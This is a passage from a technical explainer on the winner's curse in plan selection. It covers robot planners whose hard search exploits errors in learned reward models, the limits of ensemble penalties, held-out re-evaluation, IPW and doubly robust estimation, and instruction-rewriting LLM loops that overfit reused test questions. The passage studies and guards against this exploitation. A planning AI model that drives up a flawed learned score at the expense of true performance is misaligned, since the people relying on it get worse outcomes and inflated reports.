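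In the example of 100 plans, choosing only the top scorer has a predicted gain of 35.5 over an average plan. The distance moved, s, is √99, so the worst-case overstatement is 99.5 and the planner cannot guarantee any gain. If the planner instead spreads its weight evenly over the top half of the plans, the predicted gain is about 11 and s is 1. The worst-case overstatement is then 10, which leaves a guaranteed gain of about 1. The bound is very cautious when the errors are independent noise, since the actual overstatement for the top scorer averages 17.7, because it also covers errors that inflate the predicted gain of the planner's preferred plans as much as possible.

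The study derives the weights with the highest guaranteed gain. Each plan's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and plans below the cut-off get no weight. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

The experiments covered two simulated walking robots and several robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average true return (higher is better). "Ensemble penalty" means the average score of five reward models minus one standard deviation.

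| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, ensemble penalty | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
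| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, a running robot, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262, well below the 412 that the cloned policy earned without searching. With the true reward, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980, so the search procedure did not cause the drop. The results on Hopper are less clear. Harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the robot fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

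Harder search helped on a window-opening task, where the return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. MPPI's random changes to the cloned plan did little damage on this task, and using the reward model raised the return by more than those changes lowered it. More labels made search safe on the drawer task, where 2,000 simulated labels gave returns of 899 with gentle search and 948 with hard search. The same number of labels did not help on the plate task, where hard search cut the return from 977 to 319.

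The usual test of a reward model did not reveal these failures. The researchers held back a tenth of the comparisons, and each model ordered between 75 and 97 per cent of them correctly. The model trained on 300 human comparisons scored highest, but hard search using that model never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. The model trained on 500 simulated comparisons ordered 88 per cent of the held-back pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return.

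Ensemble disagreement was not a reliable warning either. It understated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes. At 2.8, about 87 per cent of the error variance is common to the models. The ensemble penalty helped on the drawer task with simulated labels, probably because the planner had found unfamiliar states where the models disagreed. It had little effect with human labels and none on the plate task. Lu and colleagues' consensus planner also gained less with a disagreement penalty than without one.

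The calibrated search estimates the error spread from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates:

1. An independent judge says which plan in each pair is better, and c is the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way.
2. The formula sin(π(c − ½)) converts c into an estimated correlation ρ between the scores and the true returns.
3. The estimated error spread is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²).
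4. The planner uses the weights with the highest guaranteed gain for that spread, and does not search if ρ is zero or negative.

If the scorer in the 100-plan example orders 75 of 100 pairs correctly, ρ is 0.71. The scores have a standard deviation of 14.1, so the estimated error spread is 10, which is correct. The formula assumes that scores and true returns are jointly normal.

Calibrated search kept 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task with simulated labels and 86 per cent on the plate task, and it succeeded in every run. With the human-label model, calibration correctly ruled out searching. On the window task, it limited the search too much, and searching harder would have earned a higher return. The cloned policy alone earned more than any calibrated search on both arm tasks in the table, so calibration mainly prevented harm from searching.

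The judge in these tests ranked plans by their true return, which a real robot's operator would not know. A human judge who shares the reward model's mistakes cannot detect them. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the plans, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When a second person ranked them, it opened the drawer in all 10.

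A smaller set of runs replaced the true dynamics with an ensemble of five learned models. Searching hard with the true reward still beat the cloned policy, by 688 to 412 on HalfCheetah and by 1,013 to 898 on the drawer task. With the learned reward, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. Searching harder with a learned reward can therefore also lower the return when the planner uses a learned world model, but these runs covered only two tasks and did not isolate the harm from errors in the dynamics.

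The largest improvement on the drawer task came from changing the reward model's training data. The researchers trained a reward model on 250 comparisons, let the planner search with it, and collected another 250 comparisons from the resulting episodes. Hard search with the retrained model had an average return of 834, compared with 504 for a model trained on 500 comparisons of recorded behaviour. Adding the ensemble penalty raised the average to 975, which was higher than the cloned policy's return. It was also slightly above the 948 that hard search reached without the penalty when the reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons of recorded behaviour.

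## Re-evaluating the chosen plan on fresh evidence

Shrinkage, pessimism and limited search change how a planner scores or searches for plans. Held-out re-evaluation instead keeps the chosen plan and estimates its return again, using evidence that played no part in the choice. The new estimate is right on average if its error is independent of the choice and averages zero for the chosen plan. Separate data guarantee the independence, but not that the error averages zero.

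The table orders four kinds of new evidence from the least independent to the most, with the errors that each can reveal.

| New evidence | Simulation noise | Noise from the training data | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds in the same model | Yes | No | No |
| A second model trained on separate data | Yes | Yes | Not if both models share it |
| Logged real outcomes, reweighted to the new policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, for actions the log covers |
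| Real execution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New seeds help only if the world model is stochastic, because a deterministic model repeats its first prediction. Suppose that, in the example of 100 plans with τ = σ = 10, random draws in the simulation cause 20 of the 100 units of error variance and the model's training causes the other 80. Simulating the chosen plan many more times with new seeds then lowers its predicted return from 135.5 to an average of 131.9, which removes less than four of the 18 points of inflation.

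### What it costs to hold data back

An operator who cannot collect new data has to withhold some of the existing data from the planner. In the earlier calculation for the double estimator, an even split lowered the chosen plan's return from 117.7 to 114.5. The next table extends that calculation to other splits, assuming that the noise variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

| Share of data used to choose | Noise when choosing | Chosen plan's true return | Standard error of the re-evaluation |
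|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10.0 | 117.7 | – |
| 90 per cent | 10.5 | 117.3 | 31.6 |
| 80 per cent | 11.2 | 116.7 | 22.4 |
| 50 per cent | 14.1 | 114.5 | 14.1 |
| 20 per cent | 22.4 | 110.2 | 11.2 |

Holding back a tenth of the data barely lowers the real return, but the resulting estimate is too noisy to be of much use. Even with an equal split, the re-evaluated return has a root-mean-square error of 14.1 points. The error is 19.3 points for the raw winning prediction, mostly because of inflation, and 7.1 for the shrunken prediction if the prior is right. Splitting the data therefore suits someone who has no trustworthy prior, or who has so much data that half is enough to choose a plan and the other half is enough to re-evaluate it.

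The average loss from splitting the data also depends on how far apart the plans are, and it is small when they are nearly tied or very far apart. For two plans whose true returns differ by d, Berman and colleagues give the average loss from choosing the wrong one as d · Φ(−d/θ), where θ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated difference. Choosing with half the data multiplies θ by √2. If each plan's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 with all the data, the split raises the average loss from 2.4 to 3.1 points when the plans differ by 10, and from 0.5 to 2.0 points when they differ by 30.

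Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst chooses a plan with the first half of the data and estimates its return with the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The two halves may lead to different choices, so the average estimates the expected return from choosing a plan with half the data. In the 100-plan example, it would be 114.5. The plan chosen with all the data would return 117.7, slightly more than the estimate.

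### Fresh simulators as a stopping rule

Engineers often train robot policies in a physics simulator whose settings, such as masses and friction coefficients, they do not know exactly. Domain randomization trains the policy on many versions of the simulator with different settings, called domains. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy trained on a finite sample of domains will suit that sample too well. Let J(θ) be the average return of policy θ over the whole distribution of domains, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n sampled ones. They define the simulation optimization bias as

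E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where both maxima are over all policies. This is the bias of the maximum, with the choice of domains as the source of noise, and it shrinks as n grows.

Nobody can compute this bias directly, because it requires the best return over infinitely many domains. Their algorithm, SPOTA, instead estimates how much better a policy could have done:

1. Sample a set of domains and train a candidate policy on them.
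2. Sample several new sets of domains and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own domains, and record how much more the reference earns.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference by resampling the recorded differences.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise repeat with more domains.

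The reference policies have an unfair advantage because they trained on the domains used for the comparison. The average difference therefore equals the candidate's true shortfall from the best policy plus the simulation optimization bias. If the candidate trained on equally many domains and each search finds the best policy for its sample, this sum is also the candidate's expected disappointment. In practice the searches find only local optima, so the candidate sometimes beats a reference policy on a domain the reference policy trained on. SPOTA then looks for a better reference policy for that domain, and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

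In step 3, the algorithm tests both policies with the same starting states and sensor noise, so luck common to both cancels when it subtracts one return from the other. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace this technique, known as common random numbers, to the 1950s. SPOTA still takes a lot of computation. With ten reference policies and the same number of domains for each policy, only one eleventh of the training simulations go to the policy the robot will use.

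Muratore, Gienger and Peters tested the resulting policies on two real machines without further training. One machine tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators succeeded in most cases, including those from EPOpt, an earlier method without SPOTA's stopping rule. The results therefore support domain randomization in general more than they support the rule.

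SPOTA's bound applies to new domains from the same distribution, but the real machine may lie outside that distribution. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation, probably because of effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear. Sampling more domains would not have revealed this problem.

### How a second model repeats the first one's error

A second model trained on separate data removes all the inflation only if the errors are pure noise. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin argue that the errors are rarely pure noise, and that researchers far too often use models to value the policies they propose. These policies pick an action for each person, such as a treatment for a patient or a discount for a customer.

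Researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision, and report an improvement in the abstract. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, which the researchers read in full. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 used a model to estimate the new policy's value, and 35 of these used the same model that had chosen the policy. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The most common justifications were that the model predicted accurately (25 papers) and that its results were stable (19). The counts may not be typical of the whole field, because the search selected papers that report a gain.

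Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy, stability and separate data are not enough. Suppose the outcome of a treatment rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An experiment assigns doses at random, and an analyst fits a straight line through the origin. With unlimited data, the line has a slope of 99.5. Its root-mean-square error over all doses is only 5.8, because it is badly wrong only for the top 1 per cent of doses.

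The line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks a dose of 1, with a predicted outcome of 99.5 and a true outcome of 0. A second analyst who fits a line to separate data gets the same slope and confirms the prediction. The error arises because a straight line can't follow the curve of the true response, and the optimiser picks the dose where this mismatch matters most. Noise and reuse of data play no part in it.

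A more flexible model may not solve the problem, because it needs regularisation, which has most effect where data are scarce. In their second example, officials assign refugees to one of two cities. A person's outcome depends on a single trait x and averages b · x in either city. Nearly everyone in the data went to city B, so the data hardly distinguish an effect of the trait in both cities from an effect in city B alone. A standard form of regularisation divides the effect equally between these two explanations.

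The fitted model correctly predicts b · x for city B but predicts only half of that for city A. People with a negative x therefore appear to do better in city A. If x has a standard normal distribution, sending them there has a predicted gain of about 0.2b per person and a true gain of zero. A second model fitted the same way to new data divides the effect as the first did, so it predicts the same gain. Much more data from city A would correct both models.

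### Large gains where none were possible

The refugee example resembles two published studies that proposed assigning refugees to American cities using a model that predicts who will find work where. Published estimates of the gain in employment ranged from 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues simulated similar refugees and 43 locations. A person's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the person and one for the location. Each location took a fixed number of people, so reassigning people could change who found work but not the expected total.

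They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The simulation was built so that the true gain was zero. Boosted decision trees, the type of model used in one of the original studies, nevertheless predicted a gain of around 60 per cent. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains. All the models passed the usual checks for accuracy and calibration.

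One of the original studies had also valued its assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the same data. In the simulation, this reduced the false gain for decision trees but left it large, and it did not reduce the false gain at all for a regularised regression model. The false gain nearly disappeared for honest random forests, but in other versions of the simulation their errors were also sizeable. Resampled data are not independent of the original data, so this was a weaker check than a second model trained on separate data.

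The simulation implies only that this way of valuing the assignments would show a gain whether or not one existed. The real assignments may still be useful. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the two original research teams, one team produced new estimates of the gains that do not depend on a model.

### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) values a new policy with real outcomes that another policy produced. Each record contains a situation x, the action a that the old policy took, the probability p(a | x) with which it took that action, and the outcome y. If the new policy π would take action π(x), the estimate is the average over all the records of

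1[a = π(x)] · y / p(a | x)

The first factor is 1 if the recorded action matches the new policy's action and 0 otherwise. If the old policy took the matching action one time in ten, each matching outcome counts ten times, to make up for the nine records that took another action. A match occurs with probability p, which cancels the division by p, so the estimate is right on average. This holds only if the probabilities are known, none of the relevant ones is zero, and the records weren't used to choose the new policy or train the model behind it.

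IPW avoids the straight-line error because it uses only outcomes of the action being evaluated. Suppose the experiment had tested 100 evenly spaced doses equally often. The second model's prediction for the highest dose depends mostly on the other 99 doses, where the line fits well. IPW averages only the outcomes at the highest dose, which are all zero.

IPW estimates can have high variance. For example, if the old policy had a one-in-ten chance of taking the new policy's action in each of 1,000 records, and that action's outcomes average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, about 100 records will match. The number of matches varies by chance, and the estimate has a standard error of 9.5. In the refugee simulation, with 43 locations and 1,000 people, IPW was unbiased but too noisy to rule out the false gain.

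The doubly robust estimate reduces this variance with a model Q that predicts the outcome of each action. It averages

Q(x, π(x)) + 1[a = π(x)] · (y − Q(x, a)) / p(a | x)

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects it with real outcomes. If the model predicts 100 in the example above, the standard error falls from 9.5 to 1.0. If it wrongly predicts 120, the matching outcomes are 20 lower on average, so the correction brings the estimate back to 100, with a standard error of 2.1. In the dose experiment, an average correction of −99.5 cancels the line's prediction of 99.5. A bad model therefore adds noise but not bias if the probabilities are correct. If the probabilities are wrong but the model is accurate, the estimate is still approximately right, hence the name.

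Both methods work best when the old policy often did what the new one would do. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested them on rules that treat the people with the highest predicted benefit. IPW was wrong by more than 10 per cent in 8 per cent of the test settings when the old policy used the same scores as the new rule, and in 32 per cent when it used unrelated scores. Estimating the probabilities from the data instead of using the known ones raised this share even more, from 6 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent, depending on the method, but it barely affected the doubly robust estimate. Li generated the recorded decisions artificially, and the probabilities were unusually hard to estimate, so the errors might be smaller with simpler real policies.

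Long plans are much harder to evaluate this way. If the old policy had an even chance of taking the planned action at each of ten steps, only one recording in 1,024 matches the whole plan, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Recordings from a policy with no randomness give no information about actions it never took. A robot with continuous actions will almost never repeat a plan exactly, so the methods need both the old policy and the one being evaluated to be random, and they compare how likely each was to take the recorded action.

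### Executing the chosen plan

Running the plan in the real environment requires no model or recorded probabilities, and it also reveals changes in the environment since the data were collected. The remaining error comes from chance variation between runs. If a plan's return has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 4, and 100 runs would halve that to 2. The runs should use the planner as it will operate in practice, including any replanning.

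Executing a plan gives an unbiased estimate of its return only if the same runs were not used to choose it. Suppose an engineer executes five finalists 25 times each and keeps the one with the highest average. If the finalists are equally good, that average is 4.7 points too high. Executing the winner again and averaging only the new runs gives an unbiased estimate. Choosing by real execution is still worthwhile because the averages are free of the model's systematic errors.

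### Cross-fitting only part of the procedure

Analysts often cross-fit the outcome model Q, meaning that they fit it on different records from those they apply it to. This does not help if they chose the policy using the same records they use to evaluate it. Li tested the doubly robust estimate on eight simulated problems where this reuse made it too high by 6 to 39 per cent of the policy's true value. Cross-fitting only the outcome model increased the average error in all eight, by 16 to 36 per cent.

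This is because an outcome model fitted to the same records has already fitted some of their chance error. Suppose a recorded outcome is 10 points too high by chance, the policy picks that action partly for this reason, and the record has a weight of 2. A model fitted to this record might predict 6 points too much, which leaves the residual 4 points too high. The record's contribution to the estimate is then too high by 6 + 2 × 4, or 14. With a model fitted to other records, the prediction doesn't include this error, so the residual is too high by the full 10 points and the contribution by 2 × 10, or 20.

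Choosing the policy on separate records avoids using the same data to choose it and to estimate its value. Li divided the data into parts, trained a new policy for each part on the remaining data, and estimated its value on the part left out. This cut the average error by 58 to 92 per cent. The method estimates the value of the training procedure rather than of one policy trained on all the data, although the two values were close in the problems where Li compared them. Seven of the eight problems used the same set of people with different simulated outcomes, so the eight results are not independent. On three datasets from real randomised trials, the uncorrected estimate was not noticeably too high.

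### When the unbiased figure is too noisy to act on

A company that already has a working plan needs to know whether the new one is better. Berman and colleagues warn that correcting the bias can add so much variance that the company can no longer clearly tell.

Suppose an existing plan is known to earn 100, and a manager will replace it only if the re-evaluation gives 95 per cent confidence that the new plan is better. With half the data held back, the standard error is 14.1, so the new plan must score at least 123.3. A plan that truly earns 114.5 reaches that score only 27 per cent of the time. In the other 73 per cent of cases, the manager keeps the old plan and gives up 14.5 points.

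Without re-evaluation, the plan chosen with all the data would beat the existing one about 99 per cent of the time, even though its predicted return is badly inflated. If the existing plan earned 115 instead, switching would be right only about two times in three, and more evidence could change the decision. A held-out estimate is therefore more useful when the plans' returns are close.

Berman and colleagues found in simulations that no correction was best for every purpose. With data resembling an online testing platform's, cross-fitting estimated the chosen option's value with the least bias, and shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error. Choosing the option with the highest raw average across all the data lost the least value. An analyst can therefore use one method to choose a plan and another to report its value.

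### Reusing the held-out evidence

Held-out data stops being fresh evidence once someone uses it to make a choice. Suppose an engineer tries ten versions of a planner, estimates the value of each version's plan on the same held-out half of the data, and reports the highest estimate. If the ten plans are equally good and the errors are independent, that estimate is too high by 14.1 × 1.54, or about 22 points, which is more than the 17.7 points of inflation the split was meant to remove.

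Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test questions, and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. Every round uses the same questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

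In preregistered experiments, when the loop reused 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for a question-classification task, but not for school mathematics problems.

GEPA, a widely used tool for improving instructions, had the same problem in its internal scores. The table compares the percentage-point gain on the 16 validation questions GEPA reused with the gain on the unused questions.

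| Task | Gain on reused questions | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question classification (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

On the mathematics task, the tool's own score rose while the program got slightly worse. The GEPA paper reports its gains on separate test sets, so these figures do not call those gains into question.

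Splitting the questions inside the loop did not help. In one version, the model chose a candidate using half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The final instructions were on average 1.6 points worse than those produced with the simple rule, though the difference could be due to chance. Every round reused both halves, so neither stayed independent of the current instructions.

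Hu and Tang got better results from an audit at the end, in which they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had not used. The audit increased the number of evaluations by a tenth, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

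### A protocol for reporting a plan's return

The following steps keep the evidence for a reported return separate from the search that produced the plan.

1. Before the search, decide what evidence will value the final plan, how much of it to collect, and what result would justify using the plan. Keep that evidence away from everyone who trains the model or tunes the planner.
2. Choose the plan with all the other data. Record its predicted return, the number of candidates, the number of search rounds, and how many versions of the model and planner were tried.
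3. Fix the plan or policy before looking at the held-out evidence. If the figure will describe a training procedure instead of one policy, say so.
4. Re-evaluate with the most independent evidence available. Real execution comes first, then logged outcomes with known probabilities. Describe the result from a second model or new seeds as a check on noise, not as an estimate of the achieved return.
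5. Value the existing plan on the same evidence, from the same starting states if possible, and give the difference with its own standard error.
6. For logged outcomes, state where the probabilities came from, how many records matched the new policy, and the largest weight.
7. Report the result even if it is disappointing. If it leads to another round of changes, treat the evidence as part of the search from then on and collect new evidence for the next report.

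A report for the 100-plan example might read: "The planner chose this plan from 100 candidates, with a predicted return of 135.5. In 25 new runs, a number we set in advance, the plan averaged 118, with a standard error of 4. The existing plan averaged 109 from the same starting states. The difference is 9, with a standard error of 3."
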